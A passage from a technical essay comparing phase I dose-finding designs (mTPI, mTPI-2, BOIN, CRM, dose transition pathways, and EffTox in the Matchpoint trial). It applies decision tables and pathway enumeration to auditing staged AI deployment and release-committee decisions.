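The middle part scores highest by a small margin, so the investigators stay, even though the same calculation gives an 80% chance that the dose is too toxic.

### mTPI-2, also known as the keyboard design

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Interval Dose-Finding Design Addressing Ockham's Razor*, changed only how the scale is divided. They cut it into pieces as long as the acceptable interval, apart from shorter pieces at the two ends. With an interval of 0.25 to 0.35, the pieces above it are 0.35 to 0.45, 0.45 to 0.55 and so on, and those below are 0.15 to 0.25, 0.05 to 0.15 and 0 to 0.05. Investigators find the piece with the largest unit probability mass. They escalate if it lies below the acceptable interval, stay if it is that interval, and de-escalate if it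 lies above.

At 3/6, the acceptable interval still has a mass of 1.29. The piece from 0.35 to 0.45 has 1.92, and the piece from 0.45 to 0.55 has the largest mass of all, 2.17, so the investigators de-escalate. Ji and Yang write in one place that mTPI-2 stays at 3/6, but this is a mistake. Guo and colleagues, who introduced the design, give de-escalation in both their text and their table, and the calculation gives the same result.

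Another group published a method that is the same as the keyboard design. *Statistical Frameworks for Oncology Dose-Finding Designs with Late-Onset Toxicities* (2020) describes that group's method separately, with its own equal pieces, but *A Unified Decision Framework for Phase I Dose-Finding Designs* (Duan, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) treats the two as equivalent. An auditor who sees both names in a comparison should count them as one design.

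mTPI-2 usually agrees with BOIN, for a simple reason. When all the pieces are equally long, the winner tends to be the one under the peak of the curve, and the peak is at x/n. So in most cells investigators using mTPI-2 are, in effect, checking whether the observed rate falls in the interval, as they would under BOIN.

Guo and colleagues also print a Bayes factor beside each decision to show how strongly the evidence favours that decision over the next best one. It is 1.68 for de-escalating at 3/6, but only 1.02 for staying at 1/3, which is almost a tie with de-escalating. A reader who sees only the word "stay" can't tell how close the decision was, so an auditor should ask for these numbers too.

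### Eliminating a dose

All three designs also use a rule that permanently closes a dose. With the same uniform prior, the investigators calculate the probability that the true rate exceeds the target. If that probability is above 95%, they de-escalate and never again use that dose or any higher one. If this happens at the lowest dose, they stop the trial.

With a 30% target, the probability is 99.2% at 3/3, 97.1% at 4/6 and 95.3% at 5/9, so the rule eliminates the dose in all three cells. At 2/3 it is 91.6%, and the investigators only de-escalate. A threshold of 96% would have kept the dose open at 5/9.

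The stopping rule needs an extra condition when investigators treat one patient at a time. Two toxicities in the first two patients already give a probability of 97.3%, so Guo and colleagues don't apply the rule until at least three patients have had the dose.

### One table for three designs

The table below uses a 30% target and an interval of 0.25 to 0.35. The BOIN decisions are the same whether the boundaries are the defaults or 0.25 and 0.35. "Eliminate" means de-escalate and close the dose.

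| Toxicities | 3 patients: all three designs | 6 patients: mTPI | 6 patients: mTPI-2 and BOIN | 9 patients: mTPI | 9 patients: mTPI-2 and BOIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | escalate | escalate | escalate | escalate | escalate |
| 1 | stay | escalate | escalate | escalate | escalate |
| 2 | de-escalate | stay | stay | stay | escalate |
| 3 | eliminate | stay | de-escalate | stay | stay |
| 4 | impossible | eliminate | eliminate | stay | de-escalate |
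| 5 or more | impossible | eliminate | eliminate | eliminate | eliminate |

mTPI-2 and BOIN agree in every cell. mTPI differs from them in three, at 3/6, 2/9 and 4/9, and each time it stays where they move. At 2/9 they move up, so mTPI isn't simply the less cautious design. It holds on to the current dose for longer in both directions.

### The dispute over 3/6

Under mTPI, investigators who see severe toxicities in three of six patients (3/6) give three more patients the same dose, even though they wanted a toxicity rate of about 30%. Ji and Yang acknowledge that many safety review boards would express concern about this. The investigators may also stay at that dose for more than one cohort. If at most one of the next three patients has a toxicity, the count becomes 3/9 or 4/9, and they stay again. At a true toxicity rate of 50%, that happens half the time.

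The design's defenders answer, with some justification, that six patients provide very little evidence. A dose exactly on target produces three or more toxicities in six patients about 26% of the time, and Yuan and colleagues, who oppose the decision, calculate a 95% confidence interval for 3/6 of 12 to 88%. Ji, who helped to design mTPI, also points out that its decisions depend on the amount of evidence. It stays at 2/4 and 3/6 but de-escalates at 4/8, and Ji and Yang add that it de-escalates at 5/10. BOIN treats an observed rate of one half the same way however many patients there are. But going from 3/6 to 4/8 adds little evidence, since the probability that the toxicity rate is above 0.35 rises only from 80% to 83%.

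The defenders also say, correctly, that mTPI minimises expected loss, but this depends on how loss is defined. In their 2010 paper, Ji and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong decision at one divided by the length of the part of the scale where the true rate lies. The penalty for de-escalating from an acceptable dose is therefore 1/0.10, or 10, while the penalty for staying at a dose that is too toxic is 1/0.65, or about 1.5. This makes the penalty for leaving a good dose 6.5 times the penalty for staying at a harmful one. The penalty for raising a dose that is already too toxic is no larger than the penalty for staying at it.

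The dispute at 3/6 depends on these penalties. The probability that the dose is acceptable is 0.129, and the probability that it is too toxic is 0.800. Staying therefore has the lower expected loss only if needlessly leaving a good dose is more than 6.2 times as bad as staying at a harmful one. mTPI's ratio is 6.5, just above that threshold. Ji and colleagues chose the penalties so that no decision would have an advantage before the first patient, which is a reasonable mathematical starting point. But that choice isn't evidence of how doctors or patients would weigh the two mistakes, and few safety boards would accept 6.5 to 1 if asked directly.

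Guo and colleagues derive the same decisions another way. They treat all mistakes as equally bad but give each of the three parts of the scale a prior probability of one third. The acceptable interval covers only a tenth of the scale, so its prior probability is high for its length. At 3/6 it ends with 46% of the probability, against 44% for the long part above it. They attribute this to Ockham's razor, the principle that an explanation should be no more complicated than necessary. If the three parts are treated as rival explanations of the data, the shortest is the simplest because it allows the smallest range of rates, and this gives it an advantage in the calculation. Using equal pieces removes most of that advantage, so Guo and colleagues say that mTPI-2 blunts the razor. They see nothing statistically wrong with staying at 3/6, but they think patient safety often outweighs statistical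 optimality.

Yuan and colleagues go further and reject unit probability mass as a measure of how toxic a dose is. In their example, the target toxicity rate is 0.20, the acceptable interval is 0.17 to 0.23, and the dose has a 90% chance of being too toxic and a 9% chance of being acceptable. Dividing each probability by the length of its interval gives 0.90/0.77, or 1.17, for too toxic and 0.09/0.06, or 1.5, for acceptable. The acceptable interval scores higher, so the investigators stay at that dose. The critics have the better case, because a wide range of harmful rates is no reason to worry less about harm.

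This matters more for AI than for cancer drugs, because lower targets usually come with narrower intervals. With a target of 10% and an interval of 5% to 15%, mTPI stays at the current dose when 3 of 12 patients have toxic reactions, which is two and a half times the target rate, while mTPI-2 eliminates the dose. If a developer accepts events in 1% of sessions, with an interval of 0.5% to 1.5%, and has reviewed 300 sessions, the same formulas would have mTPI hold at two to nine events. Nine events is three times the accepted rate, and the probability that the true rate is above 1.5% is 98%. mTPI-2 would step back at five or more events.

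The elimination rule could prevent this, but only if the developer applies it first. In the same example, it would close the stage at six or more events. But Guo and colleagues note that under mTPI, investigators check for elimination only when the decision is already to de-escalate. At six to nine events, the developer would close the stage if it checked the elimination rule first, and hold the deployment otherwise. A protocol that uses both rules should specify their order.

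### Different settings, same table

People who approve a rule may argue at length over changes to its settings that have no effect on the table. Lu showed this for BOIN by drawing 100,000 random pairs of φ1 and φ2 for each of several targets and comparing the tables they produced. With a 30% target, cohorts of three and at most 12 patients per dose, only 36 different tables are possible. Any φ2 between 36.8% and 54% gives the same de-escalation decisions as the default of 42%.

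The decisions stay the same because patients come in whole numbers. As φ2 rises from 36.8 to 54%, the boundary λd moves from about 1/3 to about 5/12. With 3, 6, 9 or 12 patients, no observed toxicity rate can fall between those two fractions, so moving the boundary changes no cell in the decision table. A sponsor that lowered its "unacceptable" rate from 50 to 40% would appear to have made the trial safer, but every patient would receive the same dose as before.

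Larger samples narrow these gaps. With a 10% target, Lu found 10 possible tables for up to 12 patients per dose and 45 tables for up to 21 patients. A deployment with hundreds of reviewed sessions has many more possible event rates, so a small change in a setting is more likely to alter at least one decision in the table. The auditor should print the tables before and after the change and count the cells that differ.

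Readers also can't reliably infer the target from a table. Lu considers a common variant of the 3+3 in which investigators treat three more patients before they settle on a dose. BOIN can reproduce this variant's table with certain combinations of targets from 18 to 29% and φ2 values from 39 to 99%. If a developer publishes only the table, readers won't know what event rate it considers acceptable.

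The opposite mistake is also possible, because the same two numbers can produce different tables. Suppose a doctor names 25 and 35% as the ends of the acceptable interval. Ji and Yang tried these numbers in BOIN in two ways. The numbers produce the BOIN columns in the table above when used directly as boundaries, but when used as φ1 and φ2 they give boundaries of 0.275 and 0.325. One toxicity in three patients is 0.333, so with these boundaries the investigators would de-escalate at 1/3, 2/6 and 3/9, and none of the three columns would contain a "stay". Yuan and colleagues warn against setting φ1 and φ2 so close to the target, since a conventional test on 30 patients split between two doses would have only a 7% chance of telling a rate of 25% from one of 35%.

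### Software that prints the tables

Software can calculate these cells. Ji and colleagues released mTPI in 2010 with an Excel spreadsheet that produced the whole table once the user entered the target, the interval and the number of patients. The `escalation` package for the statistical language R has a function for mTPI-2, described in R Documentation's *get_mtpi2*.

A newer R package, FIND, is more useful for an audit because it prints the tables of several designs side by side. Its manual, *Objective Comparison of Phase I Dose-Finding Designs* (Ji and Zhang, 2025), covers the 3+3, BOIN, mTPI-2, i3+3 and G3. The i3+3 compares x/n with the interval but makes an exception for small samples. If x/n is above the interval but would have been below it with one toxicity fewer, the investigators stay at the current dose. G3 follows the 3+3 at three and six patients and uses an interval of 0.20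 to 0.29 for all other numbers of patients, which fills the columns that the 3+3 leaves blank. The package can also simulate trials under each design.

FIND doesn't include the original mTPI, so its output won't show the disagreement at 3/6. An auditor can add the mTPI cells using the cumulative beta function found in most spreadsheet programs, as in the calculation above. The result is worth checking against a published table, since even specialists get this cell wrong. Ji and Yang made the slip noted earlier, and a rough approximation in an appendix by Guo and colleagues favours de-escalation under mTPI at 3/6, although their main text and the exact calculation both give "stay".

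The user also has to enter the interval correctly for each design. In an example with a 25% target, Ji and Zhang enter 0.15 to 0.35 for BOIN but 0.20 to 0.30 for the i3+3. The BOIN inputs are the default φ1 and φ2, which give boundaries of 0.197 and 0.298, so the two designs have nearly the same interval. Their decisions still differ at 1/3, where investigators de-escalate under BOIN and stay under the i3+3. If someone entered 0.20 and 0.30 as φ1 and φ2 to make the inputs match, BOIN's lower boundary would rise to 0.224, and the decision at 2/9 would change from stay to escalate.

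For a large deployment, the full grid becomes unreadable, since a table for every count up to 300 sessions has 45,450 cells. Yuan and colleagues use a shorter layout that gives two numbers for each n: the highest event count at which to escalate and the lowest at which to de-escalate. A developer who makes decisions only after every 100 sessions would need three of these pairs to cover the first 300, plus the count at which each stage closes.

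## Tabulating rules that depend on history or judgement

An interval design fits in a table because each decision depends only on the count at the current dose. Other rules also use earlier results, or leave the decision to people who may consider anything. Auditors can still examine such a rule before the first patient or user arrives, either by listing its decisions for every possible sequence of results or by simulating many trials and recording how often each decision follows each count.

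### One count, several decisions

The continual reassessment method (CRM), the design that Oron and Hoff simulated, bases every decision on a single curve for all doses. *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies* calls it a design with memory. Before the trial, investigators guess the toxicity rate at each dose. In a simple version of the method, the curve is then

rate at dose i = (sᵢ)ᵃ,

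where sᵢ is the guess for that dose and a is a single number estimated from all the patients. If a is 1, the guesses stand. A value below 1 raises the estimated rate at every dose, and a value above 1 lowers it. After each cohort the statistician updates a, and the next patients receive the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target.

Viola, a British trial in people whose leukaemia had returned after a stem cell transplant, used this version. Every patient received a fixed dose of azacitidine, and the investigators wanted to know how much lenalidomide they could add. *Dose Transition Pathways* (Yap, Billingham and colleagues, 2017) gives the guessed toxicity rates for the seven doses as 3, 7, 12, 20, 30, 40 and 60%. The lowest dose was azacitidine alone, and the next four added 2.5, 5, 10 and 15 mg of lenalidomide. The target toxicity rate was 20%, and the first patients received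 5 mg of lenalidomide.

Suppose one of those first three patients has a toxicity. Under the Viola prior, in which the logarithm of a has mean 0 and variance 0.75, a falls to about 0.63. The estimated rates for the four lowest doses become 11, 19, 26 and 36%. The second is closest to 20%, so the next cohort steps down to 2.5 mg. Suppose instead that the first three patients tolerate 5 mg, the next three receive 10 mg, and one of them has a toxicity. Then a is about 0.98 and the estimated rate at 10 mg is 21%, so the next cohort stays there. The count at the current dose is 1/3 in both cases, but the decisions differ, so no single table entry for 1/3 could be correct for both.

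Few trials use CRM. Wheeler and colleagues cite a review in which 59 of 1,712 trials published from 2008 to 2014 used it. Yap and colleagues think one reason is that doctors see CRM as a black box, whereas anyone can work out in advance what the 3+3 will do.

### Dose transition pathways

Their remedy is to work out CRM's decisions in advance too. A dose transition pathway is one possible sequence of toxicity counts in the coming cohorts, with the dose that the rule assigns after each. A cohort of a patients can have anything from zero to a toxicities, which makes a + 1 outcomes, so b cohorts have

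(a + 1)ᵇ

pathways. (This a is the cohort size, not the number in the curve.) Three cohorts of three patients have 4³, or 64, which fit on two pages. Ten cohorts have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, which nobody will read. Yap and colleagues therefore recommend printing the first three cohorts, when the investigators know least about the drug, and printing the next three once those results are in.

These are some of the pathways for Viola, with doses in milligrams of lenalidomide. A dose of 0 mg means azacitidine alone.

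| First cohort | Second cohort | Third cohort | Next decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/3 at 5 mg | 0/3 at 10 mg | 0/3 at 15 mg | 25 mg |
| 0/3 at 5 mg | 1/3 at 10 mg | 1/3 at 10 mg | 5 mg |
| 1/3 at 5 mg | 0/3 at 2.5 mg | 1/3 at 5 mg | 5 mg |
| 0/3 at 5 mg | 3/3 at 10 mg | 0/3 at 0 mg | 2.5 mg |
| 1/3 at 5 mg | 2/3 at 2.5 mg | 0/3 at 0 mg | 0 mg |
| 1/3 at 5 mg | 2/3 at 2.5 mg | 2/3 at 0 mg | 0 mg |
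| 2/3 at 5 mg | 2/3 at 0 mg | none | stop the trial |

The fourth and fifth rows show the effect of memory most clearly. In both, three toxicities have occurred among nine patients, and the latest three patients have all tolerated the lowest dose. The dose goes up in one case and stays the same in the other because the toxicities occurred at different doses. Three toxicities at 10 mg are weaker evidence against 2.5 mg than two toxicities at 2.5 mg. Most doctors would probably agree, but a table with a single entry for 0/3 would give the same decision in both cases.

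The Viola investigators looked through all 64 pathways and accepted every decision to go up, stay or go down, objecting only to the rule for stopping. If two or three of the first three patients had toxicities, the curve would imply a high rate even at the lowest dose, but the investigators were unwilling to stop before anyone had tried that dose. They would consider stopping only after three patients had tried it and at least two of them had toxicities.

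The statisticians then took a stopping rule of the form "stop if the probability that the lowest dose has a toxicity rate above 30% is greater than y" and adjusted y until the pathways matched what the investigators wanted. They settled on 0.72, though nearby values may well give the same pathways. The revised rule stops some trials after two cohorts, which reduces the 64 pathways to 52 distinct ones.

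A change that makes sense in a few pathways can still make a rule worse on average. The statisticians therefore repeated the simulations with the revised design, and Yap and colleagues report that its operating characteristics remained favourable. The investigators and the trial's steering committee then approved the list, and the statisticians put it in the trial protocol.

Anyone approving such a list should ask about the last two rows of the table. In both, two of the first three patients on azacitidine alone have toxicities. In one, the trial stops after four toxicities in six patients, but in the other it treats three more people after five in nine. It continues there because two of three patients had tolerated a dose of 5 mg. A patient might still want to hear this explanation before enrolling, and the list at least allowed the committee to ask for it.

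Such lists can also save time. Suppose the first cohort has one toxicity, and the first two patients in the second cohort each have one at 2.5 mg. The third cohort will receive azacitidine alone whatever happens to the sixth patient, so the investigators needn't wait for that result. The team running another trial, Matchpoint, consulted its pathways at dose meetings to see which outcomes would change the dose, according to *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial*.

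The Viola trial soon departed from its printed list of pathways. Craddock, Slade and colleagues (2019), in *Combination Lenalidomide and Azacitidine*, report that one patient mistakenly received 25 mg instead of 15 mg in the first treatment cycle, and that early dropouts made the cohorts uneven. The statisticians recalculated the pathways from the actual results. The dose finally chosen was 25 mg, with an estimated toxicity rate of 15% and a 90% interval from 5 to 31%. Craddock and colleagues credit the design and its pathways with saving substantial time. They may be right, but they had no similar trial without pathways for comparison, and Yap, who invented the tool, was one of them.

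For an AI deployment, the number of paths grows much faster. A batch of 100 reviewed sessions can contain anything from 0 to 100 events, so three batches have 101³ paths, or just over a million. If the protocol treats three or more events in a batch alike, each batch has only four distinct outcomes (zero, one, two, or at least three events), and the list is back to 64 paths. The protocol itself has to contain this grouping, because an auditor who merged three events with 30 to shorten the printout might hide that the two counts lead to different decisions.

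A path list also shows whether a rule depends on history. The auditor groups the paths by the current stage and its running count, then looks for groups that contain more than one decision. If there are none, an ordinary table is enough. BOIN's formula uses only the count at the current dose, so its paths would give one decision per group, except where the trial has already closed the dose above. *Working with dose-paths*, Brock's guide to software that prints these lists, nevertheless describes both BOIN and CRM as using the results from all doses.

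### Calculating with a complete list

Investigators can read only a few dozen paths, but a computer can use all of them. Given the true toxicity rates, the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its cohorts' results. If the Viola investigators' guesses of these rates were right, the first path in the table would have a probability of 0.88³ × 0.80³ × 0.70³, or about 12%. Adding the probabilities of all paths that end in the same recommendation gives the exact probability of that recommendation, without simulation.

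Brock does this for a CRM design with five doses, a 25% target and four cohorts of three patients. The trial stops if there is at least a 90% probability that the lowest dose has a toxicity rate of 35% or more. If the true rates are 5, 10, 25, 40 and 60%, as the investigators guessed, the chance of stopping without a dose is about 0.01%. If they run from 45% at the lowest dose to 81% at the highest, the chance is only 30%, so a trial in which every dose is far too toxic has about a 70% chance of still being open after 12 patients. Both calculations use the same list of paths with different probabilities.

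The list also showed that an instruction was missing. CRM has no stopping rule unless someone writes one, so before Brock added the rule, the design recommended a dose at the end of every path through the first two cohorts, including the one in which all six patients had toxicities.

The number of calculations needed for complete enumeration grows quickly with the number of cohorts. Brock counts 1,365 separate calculations of the curve for five cohorts of three, far fewer than a typical simulation needs. Eight cohorts take 87,381, slightly more than 10,000 simulated trials of the same length would need. Early stopping reduces the number of paths to enumerate. A version of Viola with seven cohorts has 16,384 nominal paths but only 4,693 distinct ones. For a longer trial, or a deployment with many batches, simulation is usually the only practical choice.

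### How often each decision occurs

A statistician can also produce something that looks like a decision table by simulating many trials and recording what the rule did each time a particular count came up. Ji and Yang did this for CRM with six doses, a 30% target, cohorts of three and 51 patients per trial. They simulated 10,000 trials in each of 14 scenarios. CRM assigns a specific dose, which they converted to escalate, stay or de-escalate by comparing it with the current one. Each cell of their table therefore contains the proportions of these three decisions instead of a single decision.

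At 1/3, CRM stayed at the same dose more than half the time. At 2/3, it de-escalated about half the time and otherwise stayed. With the same target, mTPI, mTPI-2 and BOIN always de-escalate at 2/3. A safety board that had seen only CRM's averages would probably not have guessed that CRM so often gives three more patients the same dose after 2/3. Ji and Yang also scored each decision from 1 for escalating to 3 for de-escalating, added up the differences between designs over all the counts, and concluded that CRM is generally more aggressive than mTPI-2 and BOIN. This sum is a crude measure because counts that trials rarely reach are weighted the same as 1/3.

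Given the whole history of a trial, CRM's decision is fixed, so a proportion of one half doesn't mean that the decision is random. The proportions vary because different histories lead to the same count, and the scenarios determine how common each history is.

This dependence can be strong. In some Viola pathways, the second or third cohort is the first to try the lowest dose, and all three patients tolerate it. The next cohort gets a higher dose if the trial arrived there after toxicity in 0/3 patients at 5 mg and 3/3 at 10 mg, and stays at the lowest dose if it arrived any other way. If the true toxicity rates at 2.5, 5 and 10 mg are 3, 5 and 60%, multiplying out the pathways shows that 96% of the trials that reach this point go up, because most of them have come down from 10 mg. If the true rates are 25, 30 and 35%, only 5% go up. An auditor could therefore honestly report either figure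 for the same cell of the same rule, depending on the toxicity rates assumed.

Ji and Yang acknowledge that CRM's proportions depend on the true toxicity rates, but still recommend that investigators examine the proportions. This recommendation seems right, provided the scenarios are printed next to the table. It would also help to print how many simulated trials reached each count, and to split any cell with mixed decisions by history. A doctor who reads "de-escalates half the time at 2/3" still needs to know which histories lead to de-escalation.

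### Proving that something never happens

Sometimes the people approving a rule care less about any particular cell than about a general guarantee, such as that a trial will never recommend a dose that has already proved too toxic. Computer scientists call a guarantee that something bad never happens a safety property. A liveness property guarantees that something good eventually happens, such as every trial ending with a recommendation. A rule needs both, because it could satisfy the safety property by never treating anyone.

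Norris and Triska used their program, which lists all 46 paths of the 3+3 with two doses, to check properties of both kinds. They wrote down outcomes that investigators would regret instead of copying the usual instructions into the program. The program tries escalating, then staying, then de-escalating, and takes the first option that cannot lead to one of these outcomes. One is having escalated from a dose with fewer than three patients, or with toxicities in more than a sixth of them. Another is seeing five or more toxicities at one dose.

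These two regrets are enough to explain the 3+3's decisions after one cohort. With one toxicity in three patients, the program can't escalate because a third is more than a sixth. It can stay at the same dose because three more toxicities would bring the total to only four. With two toxicities in three patients, three more would bring the total to five, so the program has to lower the dose. A release committee could use the same method, since people often find it easier to name the outcomes they could not defend than to fill in a grid.

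To check the safety property, Norris and Triska had the program search for any path that recommends a dose at or above a level where two or more toxicities have occurred. It searched every trial with one to eight doses in less than ten minutes and found no such path. This is stronger evidence than a simulation in which the failure never occurs, because a simulation can miss a rare path. The result holds only if the program represents the rule correctly, and it doesn't cover doctors who depart from the rule.

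The liveness property is easy to confirm for two doses by reading the list, since all 46 paths end with a recommendation. Of these, 19 recommend using neither dose, 21 recommend the lower dose and six recommend the higher. These counts don't show how likely each recommendation is, because some paths are much more likely than others.

A proof also covers only the property that somebody thought to state. Norris (2025), in *Dose-Escalation Trial Protocols that Extend Naturally to Admit Titration*, re-examined the two-dose trial and found what he considers a new flaw, which is that the 3+3 can recommend a higher dose after a worse result. If one of six patients has a toxicity at each dose, the 3+3 recommends the higher dose. If none of six has one at the lower dose and two of six do at the higher, it recommends the lower. Norris argues that the first result is more worrying, because someone harmed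 by the lower dose would also have been harmed by the higher one, while the reverse need not be true.

I would not expect every oncologist to agree, since 1/6 at the higher dose is better direct evidence about that dose than 2/6.

 

The disagreement is about how to rank two records, and the same question arises for AI. An event at an early, restricted stage may be a worse sign than one at a later stage, but only if the later stage has all the risks of the earlier one.

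An auditor of a deployment protocol could check similar properties, such as the safety property that the developer never advances while a serious event is under investigation, and the liveness property that every hold ends in a decision within 30 days. If the protocol is precise enough to program, a computer can search for paths that violate either property.

### Rehearsing a committee's decisions

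Many of the blank cells in published AI protocols stand for decisions left to a committee. A program can't enumerate those decisions, but the auditor can ask the committee what it would decide. The Viola investigators did something similar when they considered hypothetical results and told the statisticians where they would stop. Before the rollout, a developer could ask its release committee what it would decide at every relevant count and record the answers in a table.

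Suppose a deployment has three stages, each with decisions after 100, 200 and 300 reviewed sessions, and the committee considers zero to five events at each decision. That makes 54 cases. The members should answer separately, before any discussion, and with the cases in random order so that they don't just pick a cutoff and apply it. A few weeks later they should answer the same cases again in a different order. The invented figures below show how seven members might answer for 300 sessions at one stage.

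| Events | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | advance 7 | advance 7 |
| 2 | advance 5, hold 2 | advance 3, hold 4 |
| 3 | hold 7 | hold 6, step back 1 |
| 4 | hold 4, step back 3 | hold 3, step back 4 |
| 5 | step back 7 | step back 7 |

The majority changes at two events and again at four. The totals show only the net change, so at four events one member may have switched to stepping back, or four may have switched to it and three away from it. The auditor should keep each member's answers and report disagreement between members separately from members who contradict themselves. The committee should also discuss the contested cases together and record the result, since it may decide differently as a group than its members' separate answers suggest.

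The Viola method can then turn the answers into a rule. Suppose the developer accepts events in 1% of sessions. Starting from a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate is above 1% is 64% after three events in 300 sessions, 81% after four and 92% after five. A rule that steps back when this probability exceeds 72% would do so at four events, and one with a threshold of 85% would do so at five. Both rules fit the cases where the committee has a clear majority, so the members have to decide the case of four events themselves. The developer should then simulate the completed rule, as the Viola statisticians did.

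Some cells may reasonably allow more than one decision. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* describes pathways in which each box lists all the treatments that meet the safety criteria, not only the one the model ranks first. A release committee could write "hold or step back" in the cell for four events, which leaves room for judgement but rules out advancing.

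The cases should also test whether the timing of events changes the decision. The auditor can present two events in 300 sessions, once with both in the first 50 sessions and once with both in the last 50. If the committee holds in one case and advances in the other, the table needs to include when the events happened. The auditor can also check whether any member becomes more lenient as events increase, for example by stepping back at three and holding at four. Such a reversal means that either the member made a mistake or the protocol is confusing.

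An automated reviewer, such as a language model that reads incident reports and recommends a decision, is easier to question repeatedly. The auditor can run each case many times and report how often the reviewer makes each recommendation, much as Ji and Yang did for CRM. But if the reviewer never recommends advancing in 20 independent runs, the true probability of that recommendation could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it never does so in 300 runs, the limit is about 1%. The auditor should also vary the wording of the incident reports, because 300 runs on one report provide little evidence of how the reviewer would handle another.

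With people, two rounds can reveal only gross inconsistency, and a contradiction is much more informative than a match. A member who chose between two decisions at random would still give matching answers half the time, and one who chose to advance on 90% of occasions would match 82% of the time. Members may also remember their first answers and repeat them to seem consistent.

### From the rehearsal to the real decision

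None of the trials described here reports showing the same doctors the same count twice, and none tested whether answers given in advance predicted later decisions. The case for rehearsing AI release decisions therefore rests on argument. But two trials that Wheeler and colleagues describe show how a real decision can depart from the plan.

In a leukaemia trial with five doses, the first three patients tolerated the lowest dose, 0.5 mg per square metre a day. CRM then assigned the highest, 6 mg, to the next cohort. The investigators were uncomfortable with this twelvefold increase and chose 3 mg. They would have caught the problem easily in a rehearsal, since the first cohort had only four possible results, including the obvious case of no toxicity. They could then have limited the size of each step before the trial began.

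The other case would have been much harder to anticipate. In a trial of the drug rViscumin, the 11th patient had a toxicity that counted as dose-limiting. After the 26th patient also had one, at 4,800 ng per kilogram, the safety committee reviewed the records and decided that the 11th patient's toxicity should not count because it had resolved the same day. The committee then gave the next patient 5,600 ng per kilogram. This may have been right on medical grounds, but anyone using a decision table would have looked up the wrong count, because the committee had changed it.

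A developer's committee could do the same by reclassifying an old incident just before a release. The rehearsal should therefore include borderline incidents, and have the committee decide whether each counts as an event before it decides what to do about the total. The protocol could also require the committee to record what it would decide under the original count and under the revised one. If only the revised count allows the developer to advance, outside reviewers will know to examine the reclassification.

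Unanimous answers in a rehearsal don't guarantee the same decision in a real incident. The committee may then know details that no list of counts contains, such as who was hurt, how angry the customer is, and what a delay would cost. Members may leave, and their replacements may never have seen the earlier answers. An automated reviewer may change with a software update, or respond differently to a case that is obviously hypothetical.

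A rehearsed table shows when the committee has changed its mind. The developer can adopt the table as the default and allow the committee to depart from it with a written reason. Yap and colleagues warn that repeated departures from a statistical model undermine confidence in it, and the same would be true of the table. If a committee departs from its table in four of its first ten decisions, the people who approved the rollout based on that table should ask for a new one.

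## What tables reveal that averages conceal, and the reverse

People who approve a rollout after reading its decision table should know what the table shows that simulated averages don't, and what it leaves out. Some of this can be worked out with arithmetic, and the rest comes from drug trials whose designers used both tables and simulated averages.

### How far one cell can move an average

Suppose two rules give the same decision in every cell but one. A statistician simulates both on the same patients, deciding beforehand which doses each patient would tolerate. The two simulated trials run identically until they reach the cell where the rules differ. If they never reach it, they end with the same record and receive the same score. If they do reach it, they may go separate ways, but a score that always lies between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. So if q is the probability of reaching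 that cell,

|average score of rule A − average score of rule B| ≤ q.

This covers most figures that designers report, such as the chance of choosing the right dose or the share of patients given too high a dose. For the number of toxicities in a trial of 30 patients, the limit is 30q. If the rules differ in several cells, q is the probability of reaching at least one of those cells.

Simulation also adds noise. With 10,000 simulated trials, an estimated success rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, and the difference between two rules simulated separately has a standard error of 0.7 points. A bad decision in a cell that one trial in 500 reaches can change the success rate by at most 0.2 points, so nobody comparing the two averages would notice it. A statistician could detect the change by running both rules on the same simulated patients, but would first have to suspect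 a problem.

Whether a simulated average exposes a mistake also depends on the true event rate. Suppose a developer accepts events in 1% of sessions, decides after 300 sessions, and steps back at four events or more, but someone has mistakenly typed "advance" in the cell for nine events in 300 sessions. If the true rate is 1%, exactly nine events occur in 0.26% of simulated rollouts, too few for the mistake to stand out from the noise. If the true rate is 3%, the developer would widen a dangerous stage in 13% of rollouts because of the mistake. A developer who simulates only acceptable rates is therefore unlikely to notice it. Anyone reading down the table's column for 300 sessions would find "advance" between two entries for "step back".

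### Three toxicities in the first three patients

The Matchpoint trial's statisticians found a real flaw of this kind by listing the pathways through their design. The trial tested ponatinib, added to standard chemotherapy, in people whose chronic myeloid leukaemia had entered its blastic phase. Median survival in this phase is 6.5 to 11 months. The disease is rare, so the team could recruit at most 30 patients.

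*Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial* describes a trial that used EffTox, a design that chooses doses by weighing benefit against harm. The design uses two outcomes for each patient, whether they respond to treatment within eight weeks and whether they have a serious toxicity. After every cohort of three patients, the software updates its estimates for all four doses. It keeps a dose only if there is more than a 5% probability that the response rate exceeds 45% and more than a 5% probability that the toxicity rate is below 40%. It then recommends the remaining dose with the best trade-off, but it doesn't skip over untried doses.

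The first cohort was to receive 30 mg a day, the third of the four doses. The team worked through the possible results of that cohort, including the one in which all three patients had a toxicity and none responded. The software then gave these probabilities.

| Dose of ponatinib | Response rate above 45% | Toxicity rate below 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mg every second day | 7.9% | 91.9% |
| 15 mg a day | 3.7% | 75.8% |
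| 30 mg a day | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 45 mg a day | 20.0% | 0.5% |

The software rated the lowest dose best but couldn't select it before trying 15 mg a day, which failed the response test with a probability of 3.7%. That left only 30 mg, which had just harmed all three patients and passed the toxicity test by a tenth of a percentage point. Because the software only approximates these probabilities, the one for 30 mg fell below 5% often enough to matter. In those runs no usable dose was left, and the software recommended ending the trial.

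The team wanted the trial to continue at a lower dose. Three toxicities in three patients are compatible with a true rate as low as 29%, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval, and nobody had yet tried the lower doses. The statisticians therefore reduced the threshold for the response test from 0.05 to 0.03, which let 15 mg a day pass, and the next cohort would receive it. This fix is not obvious, because it loosens a test of benefit to correct how the design handles harm. Some safety committees might have preferred to stop, but with the list of pathways the clinicians could make that choice themselves instead of leaving it to the software.

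To check whether the simulated averages would have exposed the flaw, we can calculate how likely the opening is in each of the team's six published scenarios, which assume rates of response and toxicity. If response and toxicity are independent, the chance that one patient has a toxicity without a response is the toxicity rate times one minus the response rate. Cubing this gives the chance that all three patients in the opening do.

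| Correct decision in the scenario | Response rate at 30 mg | Toxicity rate at 30 mg | Chance of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| choose 45 mg a day | 50% | 10% | 0.01% |
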